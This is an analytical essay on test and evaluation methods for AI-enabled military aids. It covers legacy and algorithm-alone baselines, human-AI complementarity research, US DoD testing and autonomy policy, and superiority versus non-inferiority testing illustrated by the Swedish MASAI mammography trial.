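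Army officials told Task & Purpose that they decided against fielding the headsets only after the procurement was complete, because of soldiers' feedback and unacceptable reliability. The comparison with existing equipment was therefore not the only reason for the decision. Still, a comparison made before the Army bought thousands of headsets could have revealed problems.

The Army also developed version 1.2, with better low-light sensors and reliability, but found it too expensive to produce at scale. In January 2024, the Army assessed that version's sensors against minimum and desired requirements, according to DOT&E. It did not operationally test version 1.2 in fiscal year 2024.

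### What current US rules ask

Current Pentagon rules are weaker on this point than the 2007 policy. DoD Instruction 5000.98, the general instruction on operational testing, took effect in December 2024. It defines operational effectiveness by how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions (DoD, 2024), which fits Gilmore's emphasis. But it does not require a comparison between that unit and one using a legacy system. Instead, DoD tells programme managers to leave enough money and time to compare results with technical and operational requirements.

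Follow-on testing under the instruction comes close to a legacy comparison. It evaluates how modifications change a system's effectiveness after the system enters service, and the instruction calls for adjusting this testing more frequently for AI-enabled systems. When a manufacturer updates a recognition algorithm already in service, the previous version is the natural baseline. This comparison doesn't help with the decision to field the first version.

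Under DoD Manual 5000.100, programmes must also write a test strategy, which should describe how the new system compares with any related legacy systems, "if applicable" (DoD, 2024). A programme could do this with a paragraph about new features, without testing any crew on the old equipment. The manual also cancelled version 3.1 of the test office's guidebook for such strategies. The baseline guidance came from an earlier edition of that guidebook, so it is still useful but no longer has official status.

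DoD Manual 5000.101, also from December 2024, deals more specifically with AI. It requires each programme's test strategy to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must consider accuracy, response time and workload, whether users can predict and interpret the system, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual does not specify a baseline for any of these measures or a pass criterion based on them, so a programme could evaluate the aided crew thoroughly without finding out whether it performs better than the system it replaces.

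The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model, such as a vehicle recogniser, on labelled examples. It therefore does not cover an assistant that uses a large language model to draft plans, but the general instruction on operational testing still applies if the department acquires the assistant as a DoD system.

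DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is a separate document for developmental testers. It lists human-machine teaming and appropriately calibrated trust among the areas where testing matters most, and leaves fuller coverage of generative AI to later editions. The guidebook is guidance and does not require testers to use any particular baseline.

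These rules may soon change. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists no replacement for Instruction 5000.98, but it does not track the manuals. It does show that the Pentagon replaced its process for setting military requirements in January 2026. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon also planned to revise its test and evaluation policies by the end of the year. GAO's recommendations concern involving testers earlier, testing repeatedly and gathering users' views, so the revision might not bring back a legacy comparison.

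### When there is no legacy system

The legacy baseline can usually be used even when an aid does a job for which no equipment exists, because people already do the job in some other way. Soldiers may search drone video by eye, or a headquarters may combine reports by telephone and spreadsheet. Critics can argue that the baseline cannot be used without existing equipment, but the 2007 policy referred to current mission capabilities, a phrase broad enough to cover such methods. The baseline in these cases is present practice, which may be the same as the unaided operator.

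A few tasks are new. If a unit collects so much sensor data that nobody examines most of it, an aid that finds anything will beat current practice. That comparison is too easy to be informative, so evaluators need a fixed requirement based on how many targets the unit must find and how many false alarms it can investigate.

### When the old system is poor

A crew with a new aid can outperform a poor legacy system and still perform badly. Suppose crews using outdated recognition software identify 55% of vehicles correctly, and crews with the new aid identify 60%. The aid would pass a test that only requires beating the old system, but its users would still get 40% of vehicles wrong. If crews fire based on those identifications, the service may need to restrict both systems.

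Beating the legacy system can therefore be insufficient, but the comparison still matters. A five-point improvement is real if crews would otherwise keep using the old software. The service should ask separately whether 60% is safe enough for the intended use. It can set an absolute minimum, or limit the aid to tasks where a wrong answer does less harm.

Buyers should be more suspicious if the old system is poor because of neglect. A service waiting for the replacement may have stopped updating the old software or training people to use it. The fair baseline is then the old system with whatever current updates and ordinary training the service could reasonably provide. Otherwise the new aid gets credit for an improvement that a software update might have achieved.

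In other cases, the unit may be unable to keep the old system because its manufacturer has stopped making parts or an enemy has learned to defeat it. The 2007 policy called for evaluation in the mission context expected when the new system enters service, so both systems should be tested against the threats expected then. If the old system can't stay in service at all, its present score still shows what the unit stands to lose, but the choice is between possible replacements. An aid may then be worth fielding even if it only matches the old system or does slightly worse.

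### The cost of a second unit

Putting two full units through the same missions is expensive, and measuring performance by the number of successful missions adds to the expense because it requires many missions. Suppose units succeed in 60% of missions with the legacy system and 80% with the new one. A standard calculation shows that a trial would need roughly 80 independent missions in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 72 hours each, that is 480 days of missions in total, whereas the IVAS demonstration had three missions.

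Planners can reduce the cost by measuring events within each mission, such as vehicles identified or targets hit, because a single mission may contain dozens. These events are not fully independent, because a crew that is tired or has misunderstood its orders may do worse on all its identifications that day. A hundred identifications by one crew therefore provide less information than a hundred spread across many crews.

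Using existing data as the baseline also saves resources. The Army's Task Force XXI experiment used data from three rotations at the National Training Center, a large exercise area in California, to establish how units normally perform. Several rotations make a better baseline than one because they give some idea of normal variation, but they can't correct for later changes in the enemy force or the scenario.

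The objection about cost is weaker for many AI aids than for a new vehicle. The Army needs both sets of vehicles to compare two generations of Bradley, but it may be able to compare two versions of recognition software on the same vehicles, sensors and firing range by changing only the software. If the aid is added to the old equipment without replacing any of it, the Army can run the legacy arm by switching the aid off.

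A service could then use recorded scenes to compare identification accuracy across many crews, and run a smaller number of field missions with both systems. The scenes would give a reasonably precise estimate of the difference in accuracy. The missions could reveal problems that don't show up in footage, such as labels that arrive too late, screens that soldiers can't read at night, or headsets that make them sick.

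## The view that an aided crew must beat the algorithm running alone

Evaluators who show recorded scenes to crews can also run the algorithm on those scenes and score its labels before any human changes them. In the vehicle example, the aided crew scores five points below the algorithm alone because it changes nine correct labels to wrong ones and corrects only four of the algorithm's errors. On accuracy alone, the service would do better to use the algorithm's labels unchanged.

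A trial without an algorithm-alone arm can't show this loss. If the algorithm alone scored 75%, the crew would score ten points above it instead of five below, but the crew's gains over the unaided operator and the legacy system would be the same. In that case, the service should ask the manufacturer for better software. When the algorithm alone outscores the crew, better software might achieve little until crews stop overruling correct labels.

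Testing the algorithm alone also takes up no soldiers' time, and a computer can label thousands of scenes overnight. But evaluators have to make sure that the algorithm is working without the crew's help. On a field mission, the crew drives the vehicle and points the sensor, so the algorithm labels footage that the crew chose, and its score partly reflects the crew's skill.

### Complementarity

The result that this view demands is complementarity, which means that the aided crew does better than both the unaided operator and the algorithm alone. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, write it as a difference, which for a military trial becomes

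complementarity = aided crew's score − the larger of (unaided operator's score, algorithm's score)

In the vehicle example, the difference is 85 − 90 = −5, so the crew fails. A crew must beat both the algorithm alone and the unaided operator, so this rule is at least as hard to pass as one that requires beating only the unaided operator.

The room for improvement over the algorithm depends on how often the crew and the algorithm misidentify the same vehicles. Suppose an unaided crew misidentifies 20 vehicles in 100 and the algorithm misidentifies ten. If the crew also gets all ten of those vehicles wrong, a crew that chooses between its own answer and the algorithm's can score at most 90, the same as the algorithm alone. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on two vehicles in 100 (0.2 × 0.1), and a crew that always chose correctly would score 98. Evaluators can count the shared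 errors if the crews and the algorithm label the same scenes.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses this case-by-case ceiling as a stricter benchmark and proves that a team that only picks one of the two answers cannot beat it. Almost any aid that offers a crew a label to accept or refuse would therefore fail if beating the ceiling were the pass criterion. The ceiling is more useful for measuring how much a crew could still improve. With independent errors, the crew in the example scores 85 out of a possible 98, so it could gain up to 13 points by learning when to trust the labels. Such training could not raise its score above 90 if the errors overlapped fully.

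Complementarity is only a relative standard, like a comparison with a poor legacy system. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a team can achieve it with very low accuracy if the human and the AI are each worse alone. The measure also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time or resources needed to achieve it. A crew that gained half a point would pass even if it took three times as long to decide.

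### Better than people, worse than the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that framed the question for later research, found that complementarity was the exception. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

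The human-AI teams did better than humans alone (*g* = +0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The same experiments therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the baseline.

The average hides a large difference between two groups of results. Where humans outperformed the AI, teams beat both, with a *g* of +0.46. Where the AI outperformed humans, teams fell short of the AI, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

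| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI, and will sometimes overrule it when it is right. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

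Vehicle recognition resembles the hotel reviews if the algorithm is more accurate than the crew, which is also when an army has most reason to buy it. In that case, the aided crew will probably do better than an unaided crew but worse than the algorithm alone. Matching the algorithm may get harder as algorithms improve. If an algorithm labels 99% of vehicles correctly, a crew that corrected every wrong label would still do no better than the algorithm if it also overruled one in 99 of the right labels.

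The results varied widely between experiments, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular aid. Teams showed a loss on tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as a gunner does. On tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the estimated gain (+0.19) was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. The AI systems all predate mid-2023, so the figures are better evidence about how people use advice than about what current algorithms can do.

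Participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that a typical study gave people one session, no practice and about 30 tasks. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each task. Teams tended to do worse than the better solo performer without this feedback (*g* = −0.17) and slightly better with it (*g* = +0.12), although the interval for the second figure runs from −0.28 to +0.34.

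The pattern was clearer where the AI explained its advice. In those cases, the estimate was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without feedback and +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) with it. Explanations may help mainly when people can check whether the AI's reasons lead to right answers. But no study had randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

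For a military trial, this is a reason to let crews practise with the aid and show them their mistakes before scoring them. A crew that first sees the aid on the day of the trial may do worse than the algorithm when a trained crew would not. The service would then have to give every unit the same practice, because crews in combat often don't find out whether they were right.

### A test against both baselines

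Khosravi and Huo turn complementarity into a formal pass criterion. They define two average gains:

gain over the human = average of (team's score − human's score on the same task)

gain over the AI = average of (team's score − AI's score on the same task)

The organisation sets a threshold for each gain, which can be zero. Evaluators then calculate a lower confidence bound for each gain by subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the estimate. The standard error measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance. The team passes only if both lower bounds are above their thresholds.

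The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the aid has to pass both. Suppose the team is no better than the AI. A false pass then requires the lower bound for that comparison to clear its threshold by luck, which happens at most about 5% of the time. Requiring the other bound to clear as well can't raise that chance. A correction would be needed if the aid could pass by beating either baseline, because two tests that each had a 5% chance of a false pass could together have almost a 10% chance.

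Testing the gains separately also avoids a bias. If evaluators subtract whichever baseline scored higher in the trial, they will tend to pick one whose score was raised by chance. When the two baselines are close, this overstates the score the crew has to beat.

Requiring an aided crew to beat both the unaided operator and the algorithm makes a worthwhile aid more likely to fail. If such an aid had an 80% chance of passing each test and the results were independent, it would pass both only 64% of the time. Khosravi and Huo therefore plan for a 90% chance on each test, which guarantees at least 80% overall. The harder comparison mostly determines the size of the trial, because the number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain above the threshold. If an aided crew were truly five points better than the unaided operator and one point better than the algorithm, and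 results varied equally in both comparisons, the comparison with the algorithm would need about 25 times as many tasks.

Khosravi and Huo applied the rule, with both thresholds at zero, to two medical studies that covered six settings and 8,723 readings. Doctors gave the probability that a patient had a condition, with and without AI. The score was 1 minus the squared error, so a doctor who said 80% scored 0.96 if the patient had the condition and 0.36 if not. Four of the six settings are shown here, with standard errors in brackets:

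| Setting | Readings | Gain over doctor alone | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) |
| Chest X-rays, design 3, with patient history | 875 | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) |
| Melanoma, AI advice | 1,508 | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) |
| Melanoma, AI advice with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) |

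In all six settings, aided doctors averaged higher than unaided doctors but lower than the AI alone, so none passed. In the melanoma study, the advice brought doctors most of the way to the AI's level, and a trial that compared them only with unaided doctors would have reported a large success.

The evidence is weaker than "0 of 6" makes it seem. The settings come from only two studies, and the losses against the AI are between about two and three standard errors, which is fairly convincing but not far beyond chance. The score also rewards well-judged probabilities, so a doctor who reached the right diagnosis but was less sure of it than the AI would score lower than the AI, though the two might rank equally on an endpoint that counted only right and wrong decisions.

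Khosravi and Huo propose a way to check an aid after an organisation has adopted it. Evaluators randomly choose which tasks to repeat with a person alone or the AI alone, and they record the probabilities used. If a type of task has a one-in-five chance of a repeat, each correction from a repeat counts five times to make up for the tasks that nobody repeated. The method directs more repeats to the comparison that is harder to settle. In simulations where one comparison was much harder, it correctly concluded 77.1% of the time that the team beat both baselines, compared with 65.1% for a standard method on the same budget. When the comparisons were equally hard, it did worse, at 39.1% compared with 44.4%.

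### Teams that beat both

Khosravi and Huo also cite a coding benchmark in which the AI agent alone completed 0.67% of tasks, programmers alone completed 18.89%, and the two together completed 31.11%. The team beat the better baseline by about 12 percentage points. The benchmark's designers built it to study collaboration, so it shows that a team can beat both baselines on some tasks, but not how common such tasks are. The result also fits the earlier pattern, because the humans did much better than the AI.

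A stock-control experiment by Baek and colleagues is more surprising, because the AI was at least as good as the people on average. In it, 69 people played a classroom game in which they ordered stock for a shop to maximise profit. In one version, players received a recommendation from a traditional ordering formula. In another, a large language model combined the formula's output with its own reasoning to recommend an order, and the player made the decision. These teams scored 0.534 on a standardised profit scale, about 10% above the better of the two baselines, which averaged 0.484.

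The players in the "human alone" arm still had the traditional formula, so in military terms they were closer to a crew with a legacy system than to an unaided operator. Their access to the formula makes the comparison more demanding. The players seem to have helped most by noticing things the model missed, such as deliveries that were never going to arrive. They also knew the results of earlier orders, feedback that most of the older experiments lacked.

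The average score of aided crews can exceed both the crews' unaided average and the algorithm's score without any crew beating both its own solo score and the algorithm's. Suppose an algorithm scores 80, half the crews score 70 alone and the other half score 90. If the weak crews copy the algorithm and the strong crews ignore it, the average with the aid is 85, compared with 80 for the crews alone and 80 for the algorithm, but no crew has done better than the higher of its own score and the algorithm's. Baek and colleagues tested for this and estimated that at least 30% to 60% of players, depending on the product, did better than both their own solo level and the model's. A service would benefit from the higher average either way, but if the gain came only from this sorting, it could get the same result by letting the algorithm replace the judgment of weak crews and leaving strong crews alone.

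Conversation may also help people use an AI well. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to one of two language models. People alone got 55.5% right. The stronger model, GPT-4o, got 71% alone and the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39%. With either model, people did better than both they and the model did alone. Both models are now old, but the result for the weaker one is still informative because people gained an estimated 16 points from a model that scored lower than they did alone.

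The results were much less encouraging when people could not talk to the AI. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received only an answer and an explanation from the AI. On average, the teams beat both people alone and the AI alone, but almost all the gain came from people accepting the AI's answer when it was right. The teams achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the AI's. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

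The older experiment is the closer match because a label on a gunner's screen is one-way advice. Its result undermines the common argument that a person should stay involved to catch the machine's mistakes. Evaluators can test this by comparing aided and unaided crews on only the vehicles that the algorithm mislabels.

### Changing the crew's part in the decision

If a crew does worse than the algorithm, the fault may lie in the job the designers gave the crew. The stock-control experiment included a third version in which the language model placed the orders and players could only give it general guidance every four periods. These teams scored 0.464, well below the 0.534 for players who made the final decision and no better than the 0.482 for the model alone. Both versions used the same kind of people, products and underlying model.

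Singh and Szajnfarber, at George Washington University, explored this by simulating a robotic vehicle crossing an area with hidden bombs. A drone films the road ahead, and either a human or an AI classifies the road as clear or not. One of them then chooses the route, and the cycle repeats until the vehicle arrives. The simulated AI is faster than the human, but its accuracy varies a lot with the terrain, while the human's is steadier.

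The researchers ran AI-only and human-only baselines, then several human-AI combinations. In one, the human and the AI divided the footage by terrain, each classifying the kind they were better at. In another, a human had to approve the AI's classifications and took over when the AI's confidence was low. In a third, the AI chose the route and the human could veto it but did not have to act. Changing only the human's role significantly changed the outcome, even though the AI's technical performance stayed the same. The results of some combinations fell outside the range between the two baselines, so evaluators could not have predicted them by testing the human and the AI separately.

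Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of bombs also greatly changed how well some arrangements did compared with others. A trial on a small range could therefore favour an arrangement that does badly over a larger area.

The simulated humans followed rules that the researchers wrote. In one arrangement, the human required less confidence from the AI after each correct decision and 20% more after the vehicle hit a bomb. Real soldiers may behave differently, so the simulation is evidence that roles matter, but weaker evidence for any particular role. It does suggest that if the aided crew does worse than the algorithm-alone arm, designers could have the crew review only low-confidence labels and repeat the trial before rejecting the aid.

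### When the algorithm may not act alone

Many officers would object that they could not choose to run the algorithm alone. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a soldier has to confirm every target, the unit cannot get the 90% that the algorithm scores without one. The best permitted result is then the aided crew's 85%, and rejecting the aid would send crews back to 84% with the legacy system.

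This argument is right for some systems, but the directive does not generally prohibit running an algorithm alone. Breaking Defense reported that Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said, when the 2023 version was released, that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the department recognises semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The phrase "appropriate levels" allows all three. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that sorts drone video for an intelligence unit.

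The policy may also change. In a letter to the defence secretary on 12 June 2026, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that a presidential memorandum a week earlier had directed an update to the directive's procedures. He worried that a revision might compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. A service that never measured the algorithm alone would have no evidence for assessing such a change.

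Another objection is that the algorithm's score covers only the conditions in the trial. An enemy may use new camouflage or build decoys, and an algorithm may then make the same mistake on every vehicle of that kind. Suppose the algorithm scores 90% in the tested conditions and 50% in new ones, while the aided crew scores 85% and 70%. The crew is better overall only if more than a fifth of the vehicles appear in new conditions, because its 20-point advantage there has to outweigh its five-point deficit elsewhere.

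But the crew's 70% is an assumption. People given one-way advice did worse than unaided people whenever the AI was wrong, so a crew might follow the algorithm into its mistakes. Evaluators can check this with a separate comparison of all the arms on scenes they expect to confuse the algorithm. Evaluators can't include every trick an enemy might invent, and that is still a good reason to be cautious about acting on the algorithm alone.

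Neither objection justifies leaving out the algorithm-alone arm. Even where policy requires a human decision, comparing the aided crew with the algorithm shows how much that decision raises or lowers accuracy. In the vehicle example, it loses five correct identifications in every hundred. A commander may reasonably accept that loss for accountability or protection against surprises, but should know how large it is. The figure also gives trainers a target, because the crew would match the algorithm if it changed four correct labels to wrong ones instead of nine.

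The objections are stronger against using the comparison as a pass criterion. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing a team with humans alone serves an important purpose when legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent full automation. If the algorithm may not act alone, failing an aid because the aided crew performs worse than the algorithm could leave units with crews that perform worse than they might have with the aid. The rule makes more sense where the service could remove the crew from the decision, as it might for sorting video.

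Frank Kendall, US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, went further at a Mitchell Institute discussion in July 2026. He argued that once an AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the military should "let the AI do it", according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026). He said that machines, unlike people, don't get tired or frightened, and that he could easily imagine a perfect AI on a rifle range with pop-up targets. He also described flying in an AI-controlled F-16, and judged the AI as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft.

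Neither example is a trial. The rifle range is hypothetical, and one former official's impression of a flight can't show how often the AI would win, or whether it would do as well at telling a combatant from a civilian. Whether a machine should make such decisions is also a moral question, which greater accuracy wouldn't settle.

Kendall attached demanding conditions, saying that the military had to be confident that the AI was better and that the machine should start out better than a human at their best. The usual algorithm-alone comparison would not meet that standard, because it uses the average crew. An algorithm that scores 90% beats unaided crews who average 80%, but it would fail Kendall's condition if the best crews, when rested, reached 93%. Beating unaided crews would also not be enough to justify removing people from the decision, since the best crews might do even better with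 the algorithm's help. Kendall also suggested using intensive simulation to check whether operators' interventions are necessary, which would require evaluators to record what the algorithm would have done each time a person stepped in.

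## Better, or no worse: superiority and non-inferiority tests

After choosing a baseline, planners must decide whether the aided crew has to beat it or only perform nearly as well. This choice can determine whether units get the vehicle aid, which fails a superiority test against the legacy system but passes a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin. Drug regulators have faced the same choice for decades, and military planners can use much of their reasoning.

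### The two hypotheses

Let *d* be the true difference in score (aided crew minus baseline) on an endpoint where higher is better, and let *M* be the margin. Both tests start by assuming that the aid should fail. This assumption is the null hypothesis, and the aid passes only if the data are strong enough to reject it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the data reject it | Where the 95% interval must lie |
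|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | *d* ≤ 0 | *d* > 0 | Entirely above 0 |
| Non-inferiority | *d* ≤ −*M* | *d* > −*M* | Entirely above −*M* |

A superiority test is therefore a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) puts the chance of a false pass at 2.5% for either test. This is half of 5% because a 95% interval can miss the true difference on either side, but only a miss on the high side lets a bad aid pass. If lower scores are better, as with missed targets, the signs reverse and the whole interval must lie below the limit.

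An aid can pass a non-inferiority test despite statistically significant evidence that it makes crews perform worse. With a 3-point margin, a confidence interval from −2.5 to −0.5 passes, although every value in it is a loss. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a guidance document for drug companies, includes this case among the possible results of a trial. An aid with an interval from +0.1 to +0.7 passes a superiority test, although the gain may be too small for any commander to notice.

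### Why finding no difference proves neither

When an aid fails a superiority test, the data neither rule out nor show that *d* is zero or less. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) makes the general point that a test can fail to reject a false null hypothesis, for instance because the sample was too small.

If an aid raises accuracy from 80% to 85% and evaluators collect 100 independent decisions in each arm, they would find no statistically significant difference about 85% of the time. They would get the same result about as often if the aid lowered accuracy from 80% to 75%. A report of "no significant difference" from this trial would therefore hardly help a buyer tell whether the aid improves or reduces accuracy.

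Carelessness has a similar effect, because it usually makes the two arms look more alike. Suppose an aid lowers crews' accuracy by six points when they use it, but flat batteries keep it off for half the trial. The measured loss will be only about three points, and a large trial could pass the aid with a 5-point margin. The same fault would make a useful aid more likely to fail a superiority test. *Points to Consider on Switching Between Superiority and Non-Inferiority* (EMEA, now EMA, 2000) warns that even random departures from the plan make a finding of "no difference" more likely. Evaluators running a non-inferiority test should therefore record when crews used the aid.

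### The case for demanding better

A new aid costs money, takes time to learn, and can fail in ways the old equipment could not. An accuracy score from a short trial leaves out most of these drawbacks. If crews score the same with and without the aid, and it brings no other benefit, the service is worse off for buying it. This is the argument for a superiority test, which requires whoever wants to field the aid to show that crews do better with it.

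The evidence from a superiority test is also easier to interpret. FDA explains that a well-run trial that shows a difference can be interpreted without outside information, whereas a non-inferiority result depends on the comparison treatment having worked as well as usual. If the baseline crews were exhausted, staying within three points of them would not show that the product works well. Superiority testing also gives a manufacturer good reason to run the trial carefully, because a sloppy trial makes its product more likely to fail the test.

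Showing that *d* is above zero does not show that the gain is worth its cost. A service can address this by requiring a minimum gain. According to FDA's guidance on multiple endpoints, some vaccine trials have to show an effect of at least a minimum size, and the null hypothesis incorporates that minimum. If a service considered an aid worth buying only for a gain of more than two points, the whole interval would have to lie above +2. An aid with an interval from +3 to +7 would pass, and one with an interval from +1 to +9 would fail, although both have the same estimated gain.

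A superiority test on accuracy is hard to pass when crews are already very good. If they identify 98% of vehicles correctly without the aid, the aid can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points. An aid that prevented a quarter of their remaining errors would raise it by only half a point, and evaluators would need more than 10,000 decisions per arm to have a good chance of showing the improvement. An aid that let the same crews decide in half the time would fail the test if it didn't also make them more accurate.

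### The case for accepting no worse

Services often buy aids to save staff or time rather than to reduce errors. A headquarters may want to sort drone video with two analysts instead of four, or a gunner may need an answer in five seconds instead of ten. If accuracy holds steady, requiring better accuracy as well would reject an aid that did what it was bought to do. EMA's draft accepts that even a modest loss of effectiveness can be tolerable if a product has a meaningful advantage elsewhere.

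This argument depends on the saving being real. A device with a blank screen that crews ignore has no effect on accuracy, so it would probably pass a non-inferiority test on accuracy in a large enough trial. Because the test can show only that an aid does little harm, the service needs separate evidence of a benefit.

Medical precedent alone does not justify a non-inferiority test in a military trial, because drug companies usually run such tests for a different reason. As FDA explains, it would be unethical to give patients a placebo when an effective treatment could save their lives, so the company compares its drug with the existing treatment and infers that the drug would have beaten a placebo. On a test range, nobody is harmed if a crew identifies vehicles unaided, so a service can run that arm directly. It therefore has to justify a non-inferiority test by the time, workload or personnel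 that the aid saves.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could save work by replacing much of the second reading without causing more cancers to be missed.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI arm, software called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists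 could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were told to reveal only after reading the images themselves.

The baseline was therefore the legacy system of two radiologists without AI, not a single unaided reader. Radiologists knew which arm they were reading, just as a vehicle crew would know whether it was using AI, and rolled a die before each session to choose the arm. In the AI arm, the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which then received standard reading. The researchers still counted these examinations in the AI arm, so the result includes the effect of the failures.

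The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that missed them and the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. A lower rate is better. The plan allowed a margin of 20%, so the researchers had to show that the AI arm's rate was less than 1.20 times the standard arm's. They calculated that they needed 100,000 women because few women develop an interval cancer.

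*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the result on this endpoint. The other figures in the table come from Hernström and colleagues.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
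| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer readings |

AI-supported screening passed the non-inferiority test because the upper end of the confidence interval for interval cancers, 1.18, is just below the margin of 1.20. It would have failed a superiority test because the confidence interval includes 1. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an absolute reduction of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval from a reduction of 0.70 to an increase of 0.28.

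The 12% difference may well reflect a real benefit, but the trial did not establish one. Some accounts nevertheless treated the benefit as established. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that the technology reduces diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. A radiologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the reduction clinically relevant.

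The test was also harder to pass than the word "non-inferiority" suggests. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the standard arm. With so few cases, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 1.35 times the observed ratio, so if the two arms had recorded the same rate, the upper end would have been about 1.35 and the AI would have failed. To pass, the AI arm had to record roughly 11% fewer interval cancers than the standard arm. An aid truly equal to double reading would have had only about a one-in-five chance of passing.

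The AI arm was clearly better at finding cancers at screening. The interval for this result lies entirely above 1, which is evidence of superiority, although on a secondary endpoint. The AI arm found 76 more cancers at screening but had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would have been found later or would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues think that many were useful early finds, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and the AI arm found no more of the lowest-grade non-invasive ones. Longer follow-up could show whether they are right. This uncertainty is a good reason not to judge such a trial on detections alone, since finding harmless cancers would count as success.

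The same issue affects sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). If the AI arm had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, so most of the improvement comes from the additional detections.

The AI arm had 48,444 fewer readings, a large reduction that followed almost automatically from giving most examinations to one radiologist. The researchers measured workload by counting readings and consensus meetings, where two radiologists discuss a difficult case. The AI arm had 65 more of these meetings. Fewer readings save a proportionate amount of time only if each reading takes as long as before, and a radiologist who has to check the software's marks without a second reader might take longer.

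MASAI is a strong case for non-inferiority testing. Its AI-supported workflow would have failed a superiority test on interval cancers, even though it found more cancers, produced almost the same number of false positives and cut readings by 44%. In a statement published by AJMC (2026), Gommers said the results potentially justified using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

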